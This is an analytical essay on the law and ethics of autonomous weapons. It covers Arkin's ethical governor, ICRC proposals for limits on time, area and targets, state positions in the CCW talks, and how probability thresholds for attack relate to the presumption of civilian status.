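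Human Rights Watch had imagined another case, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller thinks a machine might well recognise the toys or understand what the mother is shouting. He concedes that a person would be better at seeing that this is a game if the guns look real and her words give nothing away. He then imagines a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend killed. As a human, this soldier can understand the mother's fear, but he may well fire before he does.

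Heller supports this with a large body of psychological research. In one experiment, Perrin, Barnett and Walrath (1993) gave trained naval air-defence officers six 18-minute simulated scenarios and asked how threatening the incoming aircraft were. The officers neglected how common real attacks are (the base rate) and took too little account of how reliable their sources were. They also remembered more of the evidence for their conclusions than of the evidence against them. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

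No machine took that test, so it measures only human performance. For machine performance, Heller cites, among other evidence, a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with about 95 per cent accuracy, roughly the human rate. Combatants, unlike consumer goods, can camouflage themselves or hide behind civilians. A full comparison would require testing military systems and soldiers on the same realistic cases.

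The argument about fear needs less evidence. Machines have no instinct for self-preservation, so commanders could order one to hold its fire until somebody shoots at it, an idea Schmitt and Thurnher take from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. The same order might get a soldier killed. Being able to wait is an advantage when a target's status is in doubt, provided armed forces are willing to lose the machines.

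Schmitt and Thurnher cite Rwanda and the Balkans as examples of what unchecked emotion can lead to. A machine would not take revenge on a village in anger after an ambush. But leaders organised much of the killing in Rwanda, and a machine would carry out such an order without the revulsion that Bassok hopes might lead some soldiers to refuse. Machines could therefore reduce the crimes that soldiers commit against orders while making it easier for leaders to order crimes.

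### Arkin's ethical governor

Machines would need some way to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, even if they were calmer than soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher begin with the procedure armed forces already use to estimate collateral damage, which they see no obstacle to automating. It predicts civilian casualties from factors such as the weapon's precision and blast, the materials of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. But the estimate only determines how senior the officer who approves the strike must be, and that officer must still weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

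Schmitt and Thurnher suggest programming an autonomous weapon with a maximum level of civilian harm for each type of target. They think accepting one civilian death to destroy a tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The limit might be higher for a concentration of tanks, or for a tank heading towards the front. A person would have to decide beforehand that these limits were lawful. Schmitt and Thurnher doubt that machines will soon be able to assess military advantage well on their own. Unless AI changes radically, they expect the people who program and launch the weapon to keep making the subjective decisions. Their defence of autonomous weapons therefore doesn't depend on machines making value judgements.

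Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, had already worked on the engineering. In the late 2000s he designed what he called an ethical governor, which he described in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A governor on a steam engine stops it from running too fast. Arkin's governor is a separate program between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. In outline, it works like this:

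1. People encode prohibitions, drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement, as logical conditions. One might forbid fire at a house that nobody is using for military action.
2. They also encode obligations, which are conditions under which the mission requires the robot to fire. It is not enough that nothing forbids an attack.
3. The program turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is a mortar" and checks them against both lists. It suppresses the attack if any prohibition applies or if no obligation does.
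4. If the attack passes, the program searches through the available weapons and aim points for a combination that would stop the target while limiting civilian harm. It withholds fire if it finds no acceptable combination.

If F₁ to Fₙ are the prohibitions that might apply and O₁ to Oₘ the obligations, the check in the third step amounts to this:

fire permitted only if (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₘ) and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ)

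Suppose a drone with such a governor found the mortar behind the farmhouse. Its orders require it to attack active mortars in the valley, and no prohibition applies. The search might replace a large bomb aimed near the wall with a small missile aimed beyond the mortar, which reduces the expected deaths among the family in the cellar from four to one. The drone may then fire only if one expected death is within the limit a person has set for attacking a mortar.

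People had also made the other value judgements. They decided that mortars in this valley were worth attacking, chose and worded the prohibitions, and set how sure the program must be that the target is a mortar. If nobody had written a rule about white sheets, the sheet in the window would not affect the program's decision. The governor itself does logic and searches for the least harmful option, both of which computers do well.

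Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in computer simulations of an armed drone. In a simulation, the scenario's designers can supply the facts, including what kind of target the drone has found. The prototype therefore showed that software can apply encoded rules to facts it receives. Recognising a mortar from sensor data in the field is a separate problem, and so is choosing the right rules. Researchers have since proposed more detailed formal models of proportionality.

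One advantage of the design over newer systems is that a military lawyer could read the lists, object to an entry and have it changed before the mission. This is impossible with a language model. However, in a case its designers did not foresee, the governor can only hold fire.

### Scoring answers that people dispute

A language model does not need a list of rules, but people still have to test whether its judgements are good. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, suggests that the standards in IHL may be deliberately vague to leave room for context and expert judgement. If so, the precise labels that a learning system needs are unlikely to exist.

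Jensen answers that states must review new weapons for compliance with the law and may not use a weapon that cannot apply the rules. He does not try to solve the technical problem. Reviewers would still need some way to tell whether a weapon can apply the rules, and for excessive harm they would face the same lack of labels.

The problem also affects Heller's comparison of machines with soldiers. He grants that machines will have difficulty judging when civilian harm is excessive, but replies that soldiers are no better at it. He also thinks that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is often too subjective, and involves things too different, for even humans to judge. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to see how anyone could show that soldiers usually get it wrong, or that a machine does just as well.

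A defender could answer that the law does not require one right answer. The ICRC's commentary on AP I, which Schmitt and Thurnher cite, allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". Testers could therefore count as errors only the answers that no experienced officer would accept. They would catch a machine that would flatten a village to kill one rifleman, but they would learn much less about how it handles cases on which careful officers disagree, such as the four people in the farmhouse cellar.

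A better reply avoids the weighing. If two weapons are equally likely to destroy the mortar and one would probably kill fewer civilians, that one is preferable however much the mortar matters. Article 57 already requires attackers to take feasible precautions of this kind when they choose a weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do the job as well with less civilian harm and no significant risk to its operator. They also argue that if the autonomous weapon is the less harmful one, a ban would leave civilians worse off. Heller goes further, arguing that a state with the safer machine would be obliged to use it.

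Testers could check claims like these by counting casualties, but the claims only compare ways of carrying out an attack. If even the better weapon would probably kill civilians, someone still has to decide whether the attack is worth making.

### Good averages and unlawful attacks

Casualty counts over many attacks can also mislead, because the law applies to each attack separately. Suppose that human crews wrongly hit civilians in 10 of every 1,000 attacks and a machine does so in 5. The crews' mistakes are scattered and hard to foresee, but the machine's all occur in the 20 attacks where farmers are carrying irrigation pipes, so it fails in 25 per cent of those attacks. A commander who launches it over farmland in the irrigation season cannot defend that decision by citing its overall error rate. Drones that run the same software may also all make the same mistake.

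Wood would reply that a weapon's limitations restrict where commanders may use it but do not make the weapon itself unlawful. If the machine's mistakes follow a known pattern, the commander can keep it away from the farms. A machine's regular mistakes may even be easier to plan around than those of a tired platoon.

Under the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried for war crimes after the Second World War, commanders are judged on the information available to them at the time. This usually protects a commander who makes an honest mistake. Good testing would remove some of that protection, because a commander who has read that the weapon fails near farmers can no longer say that the result was a surprise.

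The right choice for a commander is less clear if the machine will make mistakes but is still the least harmful weapon available. Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the military staff, and stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A precision bomb would kill everyone inside. A small drone with a gun would kill the soldiers, whom it recognises by their uniforms, and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

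One objection is that the bomb would kill the cleaners incidentally, whereas the drone would aim at them, and AP I forbids making civilians the object of attack. Wood replies that only the commander attacks, because the drone is not an agent, and that the commander's target is the headquarters with either weapon. The bomb is even less able than the drone to tell civilians from soldiers. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be unlawful because the drone would kill fewer civilians.

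Much of this argument depends on treating the building as the target. The drone would leave the building standing and shoot the people in it one by one, and the ICRC treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack. On that view, the commander is launching a series of attacks on people, knowing that some will be cleaners. If the commander instead sent in a soldier who always shot anyone holding a broom, few lawyers would accept the excuse that the soldier's target was the building.

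Even so, refusing to use the drone would not save the cleaners if the bomb were the only alternative. Wood's argument is persuasive when the commander has to choose between these two weapons, but less so if the commander could wait until the cleaners had gone home or leave the headquarters alone. The bomb is a lawful alternative only because Wood stipulated that twenty civilian deaths would not be excessive.

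## The case for people setting limits before a machine acts

Schmitt and Thurnher expected the people who program and launch an autonomous weapon to keep making the subjective decisions. The ICRC and several governments want to require a stricter version of this. Under their proposal, the person who activates the weapon would make all the legal judgements the attack requires and set limits on what the weapon may strike, where, for how long and how many times. The machine would then search and strike within those limits without having to make value judgements.

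Setting limits before a machine acts appeals to people who disagree about much else. In a SIPRI study, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found defenders of both human and machine judgement in the CCW talks, and a third group between them. This group holds that only people are responsible, but that they may, and perhaps should, rely on machines where that is likely to reduce unlawful harm. Limits set in advance leave the judgement to a person, as the defenders of human judgement want, while letting a machine carry it out, which the third group accepts.

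Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, explain more fully SIPRI's finding that machines may perform "aspects" of legal decisions. The 27 legal experts at their workshop gave familiar reasons why this permission has limits, including that the law places duties on people and that some of its standards are hard to reduce to a formula. None of these reasons determines how long before a strike a person may make the judgement.

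### When an attack begins

AP I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify when an attack starts. The starting point matters because the main duties to verify a target and weigh civilian harm apply to attacks.

Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways to decide when an attack begins. The first is to identify when a person or object first comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon picks out a target, or earlier, when it starts comparing sensor readings with its target profile and so endangers everything within reach. The second is to identify the human act that sets off the violence. A 1996 CCW protocol on mines supports this approach, because its ban on indiscriminate use covers the placement of a mine, which happens long before anyone steps on it. The nearest equivalent for an autonomous weapon is activation, though the comparison is weaker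 if someone switches the weapon on at an airfield and it starts searching only when it reaches a distant valley.

The ICRC chooses the moment of activation, relying partly on the mine protocol and partly on the argument that nobody is left to make the assessment afterwards. The second argument assumes that only people may make the assessment, so it will not persuade a government that thinks a machine may do so. The comparison with mines does not depend on that assumption.

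The United States told the CCW talks in 2019 that merely activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single firing might be only part of one. Bruun and colleagues point out that each new attack requires a new legal assessment, so a government that counts fewer attacks has fewer assessments to make. However a government counts attacks, the duty of constant care covers military operations as a whole, so it binds a commander even before the first shot.

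If the ICRC is right, whoever activates the weapon has to be satisfied of something like this:

for every target x, place p and time t that the limits allow and that the user can reasonably foresee, a strike on x at p and t would be lawful

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to assess every strike it might carry out, most of which will never happen. This is more demanding than assessing a single strike on a known building. IHL does not require certainty, however, and sets no maximum failure rate. States have proposed that users be "reasonably certain" or have "sufficient assurance" of the effects.

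Proportionality is especially hard to judge this way, because the commander has to weigh harm against advantage for a target that nobody has found yet. When several munitions target radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to value each radar by what its loss contributes to the whole attack. Unrelated strikes need separate assessments. In practice, the commander has to be satisfied that even the least useful strike within the limits would justify the civilian harm expected from it. Each limit on the weapon rules out some possible strikes, and if the limits are tight enough, a person can assess those that remain.

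### One hour at sea and two days near a town

Suppose a commander sets a weapon to strike one class of enemy warship in a patch of open sea. It may operate for one hour and strike at most twice. A patrol aircraft has just confirmed that no civilian vessels are in the area. On land, a second commander learns that the enemy has requisitioned civilian trucks to carry soldiers to the front, and sets a similar weapon to strike trucks of that model on the roads around a town for two days.

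| What can change after activation | Warships, one hour | Trucks, two days |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the target | A warship remains a military objective unless its crew surrenders | A truck becomes civilian again when the army stops using it |
| Other things that match the profile | Merchant ships differ in shape and sound | Families may flee in trucks of the same model |
| Civilians nearby | A fishing boat may arrive, but only from close by | Markets open, schools close for the day and people leave their homes |
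| Value of the strike | It is unlikely to change much within the hour | The front may move, or the truck may be returning empty |

The first commander can check most of this beforehand. A ship travelling at 20 knots can enter the area during the hour only if it starts within 20 nautical miles of the edge, and an aircraft can search that far. But a truck averaging 50 kilometres an hour could cover 2,400 kilometres in two days, so no patrol can list every vehicle that might arrive.

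Time also multiplies mistakes. Suppose six civilian trucks an hour use the road, and the profile wrongly matches one civilian truck in a hundred. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong match among n trucks is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of at least one mistake is about 6 per cent over one hour, with six trucks, and about 94 per cent over two days, with 288 trucks. A cap of two strikes would limit the number of deaths but do little to prevent the first mistake. The true figure could be higher or lower because real errors are often not independent. A profile that misclassifies one canvas-covered truck as a troop carrier may misclassify them all.

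The ICRC draws a similar contrast. A weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one triggered by repurposed utility trucks could easily strike fleeing civilians. The ICRC would call an attack with the second weapon indiscriminate, because the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes.

Even during the hour at sea, the warship's crew might surrender by lowering its flag after forty minutes, and a target profile based on the ship's shape would not detect this. The commander has to judge beforehand that a surrender is unlikely, or have someone keep watch who can call off the strike.

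### What the ICRC wants states to prohibit and restrict

The ICRC has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its proposals follow largely from the demand that a person foresee every strike. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose strikes are impossible, or nearly impossible, to foresee.

The first ban would cover weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The user would need to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains and how the weapon might fail. A crew that drops a laser-guided bomb similarly has to know that smoke can interfere with the laser. The experts convened by Bruun and colleagues thought a user should know which people or objects the weapon could strike, what would trigger it, how its surroundings could affect it and when someone could intervene. Several thought it neither legally nor practically feasible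 to require deep knowledge of the programming.

Those experts also agreed that a weapon that attacks everything that moves would be unlawful. They disagreed about weapons that keep learning in the field. At least a handful considered such weapons indiscriminate no matter how people use them, while a few answered that learning could make a weapon more reliable if testers had first examined its ability to learn. The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among its likely examples of unpredictable weapons. Read literally, that wording would include even a weapon whose classifier stopped learning before deployment.

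The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. The main reason is that a soldier can quickly surrender or be out of the fight after the weapon is activated. The ICRC also cites the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A commander who releases a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury could have foreseen that it may keep striking people who are already out of the fight.

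This ban would go beyond what the ICRC says existing law clearly forbids. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations, but this claim is only about risk and leaves room for exceptions. The ICRC defends the ban by pointing out that states have often banned weapons that the general rules did not absolutely prohibit. It also thinks bans work best before armies have the weapon, as with blinding lasers.

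For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes restrictions:

- The weapon may strike only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- The user must limit how long it operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike.
- The user may activate it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise it, intervene in time and switch it off. Otherwise it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

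Limiting targets to those that are military "by nature" excludes many military objectives, because AP I also recognises objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use, such as a hill or a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross. Most of the experts in SIPRI's workshop thought autonomous weapons raised fewer problems against targets that are military by nature, but this did not commit them to banning attacks on other military objectives. One argued that what matters is whether technical indicators can describe the target.

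The history of landmines supports the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports the restrictions it proposes for other autonomous weapons. States first restricted mines in 1980, and in 1996 they added requirements for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. A year later, most states decided that restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned them. Fences and timers are similar in kind to the limits the ICRC now proposes. A defender of those limits can answer that anti-personnel mines were an unusually bad case, because they targeted people and many lay where civilians lived. The ICRC's proposals would rule out both targeting people and use where civilians live, and states have not banned anti-vehicle mines outright.

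### Whether judgement in advance is real judgement

Lieblich would say that the person at the launch site has only used a program to bind the state's discretion, and that nobody considers the target. The closest legal text to this complaint is the rule that an attack must aim at a "specific military objective". Bruun and colleagues found that experts disagreed about what "specific" requires. Some thought a class of targets was specific enough, so a commander could direct a weapon at "tanks in this area". Others pointed to a rule in AP I against treating several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one, which might forbid sending a weapon after several distinct targets on one mission.

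A useful test is whether the commander would decide differently if he or she could see each target just before the strike. The commander at sea would nearly always make the same decision about each warship, because little that matters can have changed, so it seems fair to say that he or she has judged those strikes. The other commander would change many of the decisions, because one truck would be carrying soldiers and another a family with its furniture. This commander has made a judgement about enemy trucks in general and is gambling that it fits the ones that arrive.

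The sea case succeeds partly because there are no civilians in the area, so the commander has almost no civilian harm to weigh against the value of the warship. The ICRC's restrictions therefore keep autonomous weapons out of most situations that require hard judgements, but they do not show that a person can make such judgements a day in advance. This is not a defect in a safety rule, but the position offers little to a commander who wants to use such a weapon in a town.

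Some states go further and read the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as requiring a person to stay involved while force is being applied. The ICRC calls for supervision and the ability to intervene, with self-destruction as a fallback where these are not feasible. Germany told the talks that people need not exercise physical control at all times, and that a weapon may lawfully deactivate itself if necessary. A self-destruct timer makes the weapon harmless at a known time, but it cannot detect changes before then, such as the trucks filling with refugees.

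### When a standard becomes a setting

Limits on the area, duration and number of strikes leave the legal standards unchanged. Designers could go further and write the standards into software as numbers. GCSP argues that using AI in targeting will push armed forces towards this and that the law will change as a result. It calls this process "objectivisation".

International humanitarian law requires feasible precautions, which states generally understand to mean those that are practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. In an example from GCSP, software might estimate how likely a precaution is to prevent civilian harm and treat it as not feasible if that likelihood is below 20 per cent and the military disadvantage is high. Suppose a warning broadcast has an estimated 15 per cent chance of preventing civilian harm and would lose the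 attacker the advantage of surprise. The program would reject the broadcast in every such case until somebody changed the threshold. A commander who learned that the target was next to a clinic might have sent the warning anyway.

GCSP expects the reasonable-commander test to be replaced by a standard of statistical certainty, at levels fixed in advance. The word "feasible" would stay in the treaty, but its meaning would become more calculable. GCSP thinks such new meanings could apply only to machines, as a separate body of computer law, but finds it more plausible that they would spread further, because an armed force will find it simpler to use the same definitions everywhere, and allies that fight together will compare their procedures and may agree on common ones.

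Good evidence supports the start of this argument, since some armed forces already estimate civilian casualties by computer. The later steps are a forecast, which GCSP describes as plausible or likely. It reports no observed cases of commanders whose decisions without the software changed because they had grown used to its thresholds.

A change in practice also does not necessarily change the law. If the police set their cameras to ignore anyone driving below 58 in a 50 zone, the speed limit is still 50, although drivers soon learn to treat it as 58. A court could likewise find that a precaution that scored 15 per cent was feasible. States can shift the meaning of a treaty through their practice, but other states normally have to know about the practice and accept it, and armed forces have obvious reasons to keep their thresholds secret. The more immediate danger is that an army comes to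 follow a private standard instead of the public one, without other states having agreed to it.

One advantage of using numbers is that lawyers can object to them, as they could to the lists in Arkin's governor. Participants in SIPRI's workshop observed that anyone who builds such indicators must be willing to express in figures how much they value different things. GCSP also thinks shared numbers could make a vague body of law more definite, though it notes that states may resist because vagueness leaves them room for manoeuvre.

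The ICRC's proposed limits are less exposed to this problem. A one-hour limit does not define "excessive", and the commander still has to apply that standard before launch. But officers could come to treat the limits as the whole test and activate a weapon because it meets all of them.

### How far states have adopted the position

States agree on the general idea. In 2019, the CCW's expert group stated that human judgement is essential and adopted guiding principles which say that people must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. Neither specifies whether the judgement must concern a particular target or how soon before the strike it must be made. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the chair of the 2020 meetings noted a view among states that the judgement had to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to the attack. That was the chair's own summary, and the phrase could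 mean a minute or a day before the attack.

The United States accepts limits set in advance but rejects much of what the ICRC derives from them. In its 2019 paper, it said that a commander could use a weapon to engage specific targets that he or she did not know of when activating it. Bruun and colleagues report that the United States tolerates some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will strike, provided the weapon keeps to its target profile and a set area. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It also requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or get further instructions. These limits on time and area resemble the ICRC's, but the commander chooses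 them, and the directive does not rule out weapons that target people.

Britain also thinks people can exercise judgement long before a strike if the technology and circumstances allow. But it has argued for prohibiting autonomous weapons that take no account of the ability to observe, recognise and exercise situational judgement.

One reason governments and experts give for opposing fixed limits, similar to Jensen's argument, is that the problem is technical, so a permanent ban would keep applying a judgement about today's sensors even after sensors improve. The ICRC could answer that states can amend a treaty, but an army that has bought thousands of anti-personnel drones will be reluctant to give them up.

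Another reason is that lawfulness depends on context. Bruun and colleagues found widespread agreement that it is hard to list unlawful uses in the abstract, and several experts thought rules on how people use a weapon matter more than rules on the weapon itself. An autonomous weapon might lawfully strike a truck on a closed military road through a desert, yet the ICRC's restriction would forbid the strike if the truck were a requisitioned civilian one. Bright-line rules always forbid some lawful acts, but with this one a commander under pressure does not have to judge how closed the road is.

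Some governments also expect autonomy to protect civilians. Russia, for example, said at the talks that these weapons make unintended attacks on civilians less likely because they remove the risks from operators' mistakes, physical condition and moral attitudes. That could be true of a well-tested weapon in a simple setting. But the worry about the trucks would remain, because the weapon could work exactly as its makers intended and still kill a family.

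States have long disagreed about what form any agreement should take. In 2022 Argentina and nine co-sponsors proposed a roadmap towards a new CCW protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. The same year, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States proposed principles and good practices. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. On 21 November 2026, the CCW's member states decided to spend two years developing an instrument, without settling whether it will be legally binding.

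## Doubt about civilian status and the use of probability thresholds

Commanders rarely have to ask who is a civilian when they send a weapon over an empty stretch of sea, but they cannot avoid the question at the farmhouse. The man in work clothes may be carrying a mortar tube or a drainpipe, and may belong to the enemy or to the family in the cellar. Article 50(1) of AP I requires the attacker to consider him a civilian "in case of doubt". If the slightest doubt were enough, armies could hardly ever attack anyone out of uniform, but if the doubt had to be overwhelming, the rule would protect almost nobody. Lawyers have lived with this uncertainty for half a century, but a program that flags people or fires at them needs a specific score at which to do so.

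### How much doubt the treaty means

The negotiators of AP I did not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes two amendments, both rejected by the conference, that would have made the rule more definite. Australia wanted to presume that a person was a civilian until his status was "otherwise established". Belgium and Britain wanted the presumption to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act.

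Article 52(3), the rule on objects, covers only things normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and only doubt about whether the enemy is using them. It protects the farmhouse, but probably not a radio mast or a bridge. Schmitt and Schauss think doubt can also rule out attacks on objects the article does not mention.

Britain stated when it ratified the treaty in 1998 that the rule on persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar statement about troops and the military situation when it ratified in 2001.

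The ICRC also lets the standard vary. Its 2005 study of customary law contains no separate rule on doubt, but the commentary calls for a careful assessment of whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". It adds that nobody may automatically attack a person who merely looks dubious. The ICRC's 2009 guidance lists some of the factors that affect the standard: the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. The ICRC repeats the test of sufficient indications in its 2025 paper on autonomous weapons.

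American policy has changed the most. From 2015, the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status, although it forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The department argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and reward fighters who hide among civilians. It reversed its position in July 2023. Caroline Krass, then its General Counsel, announced in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that there is a "legal duty to presume" that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

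The same revision allows an attack despite "some doubt" if commanders act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. Schmitt (2023), in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, welcomed the change and found both parts of it consistent with customary law. He thinks the important question is when doubt makes an attack unreasonable.

Nasu and Watts (2023), in a post for the same series, *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, thought the revised manual went further than AP I, the treaty the United States had refused to join. AP I's rule applies only once there is doubt, whereas the manual seemed to them to require soldiers to start by treating everyone as a civilian. They also asked whether a headquarters could overcome the presumption on behalf of its soldiers. This matters for software because a headquarters that approves a machine's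 target list and sends it to a drone crew would be overcoming the presumption for that crew.

A lawyer who has advised US commanders pointed out in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that the manual does not specify what degree of certainty overcomes the presumption of civilian status.

States probably differ less in practice than in how they word their rules on doubt. Nasu and Watts report that Norway's manual has attackers weigh the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which is close to what the American and British texts allow. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether attacking soldiers or civilians should bear the risk when fighters dress as civilians. The stricter the presumption of civilian status, the more of that risk falls on the soldiers.

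### Why an accurate classifier can flag mostly civilians

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 200 are fighters. The army has a classifier that scores each person from drone video, phone records and other data, and the army can choose between two settings.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters correctly flagged | 90% | 60% |
| Civilians wrongly flagged | 5% | 0.5% |
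| Number of fighters flagged, out of 200 | 180 | 120 |
| Number of civilians flagged, out of 9,800 | 490 | 49 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | about 27% | about 71% |

The looser setting sounds impressive, since it catches nine fighters in ten and clears 95 per cent of civilians. Yet nearly three-quarters of the people it flags are civilians. There are 49 civilians in the town for every fighter, so a small error rate among civilians produces more names than a high success rate among fighters. If b is the proportion of fighters in the population (the base rate), s the share of fighters the classifier catches and f the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then:

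P(fighter, given a flag) = s·b / [s·b + f·(1 − b)]

The result depends heavily on where the army uses the classifier. In a camp where half the adults are fighters, a flag at the looser setting would be right about 95 per cent of the time, leaving far less doubt than in the town, even though the software and its error rates would be the same. Neither a manufacturer nor a commander can therefore work out how much doubt a flag leaves from the error rates alone, without knowing the place.

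The commander also has to estimate b, usually without a reliable count of the fighters. If the town contains only 50 fighters, the stricter setting flags 30 of them along with about 50 civilians, and its success rate falls from 71 to 38 per cent. People also neglect base rates, as the naval officers did when they judged incoming aircraft in the experiment that Heller cites.

A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If a separate system with the stricter setting's error rates also flagged the person, the probability would rise from 71 per cent to more than 99. But a second drone filming the same drainpipe is likely to make the same mistake, and an analyst who reviews the same video after seeing the flag may make it too.

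### Deriving a threshold for attack

Suppose the army does have a trustworthy probability p that a particular person is a fighter. Let B be the value of hitting a fighter, including any harm he would otherwise have done, and let H be the badness of killing a civilian by mistake, measured on the same scale. Leaving the person alone counts as zero. On average, an attack does more good than harm only if:

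p × B > (1 − p) × H

Expanding the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives:

p > H / (H + B)

If killing a civilian is nineteen times as bad as hitting a fighter is good, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 per cent. At either setting, the average probability that a person flagged in the town is a fighter is well below that. To reach 95 per cent on average while still correctly flagging 120 fighters, the stricter setting could wrongly flag only about six of the 9,800 civilians.

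Any probability threshold t for attacking implies a ratio between the harm of killing a civilian (H) and the benefit of hitting a fighter (B). That ratio, H/B, equals t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 95 per cent implies a ratio of nineteen. A machine can apply the threshold faultlessly, but it cannot find the ratio in its data, so somebody chooses it even if nobody discusses it. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 80 per cent because it worked well in trials has in effect decided that a civilian's death is four times as bad as hitting a fighter is good.

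The ratio also depends on what is at risk. Suppose H is 10 and the man with the long object may be about to fire on a soldier, so that B, the value of stopping him, is also 10. The threshold is then 50 per cent. If he can damage only an unmanned vehicle, B might fall to 1, and the threshold would rise to 91 per cent. The British and French statements allow the protection of troops to limit the benefit of the doubt, but an army that sends a machine instead of a soldier loses much of that justification. It should therefore require more certainty before the machine fires, even if the machine identifies targets no better than a soldier would.

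The derivation compares attacking now with not attacking at all, but the commander may be able to wait ten minutes and see what the man puts down. Article 57's duty to verify the target still applies, so a score of 96 per cent does not excuse a commander who could easily have looked again. The formula also treats each decision separately. A force that carried out 1,000 strikes on people who each had a true probability of exactly 95 per cent of being lawful targets would expect to kill 50 civilians by mistake, even though every strike met the test.

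### A sliding scale or a minimum

Schmitt and Schauss defend a sliding scale, on which the attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They compare the value of the desired effect, discounted by the chance of achieving it, with the value of the unintended harm, discounted by the chance of causing it. The chance of achieving the desired effect depends on the chance of having the right target, the chance that the strike kills, and how far the death would bring about that effect. Killing an insurgent commander may achieve little if his group can replace him the next day.

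For a single person who is either a fighter or a civilian, the chance that the strike kills him is normally the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Schmitt and Schauss's inequality then reduces to H/(H + B), where B is the value of the effect expected from his death. They offer the inequality as a way for a commander to organise the considerations, and warn against applying it mechanically because they think nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically. A programmer who needs a number would have to disregard this warning.

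Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that such balancing can permit soldiers to intentionally kill people who are probably civilians. The formula does allow this. If stopping an insurgent leader is worth four times as much as a civilian's death is bad, the threshold is 20 per cent, so an attacker could kill a man who was 80 per cent likely to be a civilian.

Haque argues that the two errors differ in more than size. A soldier who attacks in error kills the shopkeeper, while one who holds fire in error lets a fighter live who may later kill someone. Haque holds that killing is morally worse than letting die, and that killing someone on purpose is worse than killing him as a side effect of hitting something else. He therefore forbids an attack, however valuable the target, unless the soldier reasonably believes that the target is a combatant.

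Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires also varies with the stakes. Schmitt and Schauss report his example of a soldier watching three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough, and if they threaten a substantially greater number, a reasonable belief is enough. Both sides therefore take the stakes into account, but they disagree over whether there is a level of certainty below which no stakes can justify an attack.

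Schmitt and Schauss answer that their approach is more faithful to existing law and that Haque brings in ideas from outside it. The ICRC's list of factors supports them, but Haque has the better legal support on the minimum. In the *Galić* case in 2003, a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe" that he is a combatant. Schmitt himself took a similar position in 2016, when he and two other lawyers, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman, urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status wherever the evidence mostly points that way, or where the officer isn't "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. That presumption would rule out an attack at 20 per cent.

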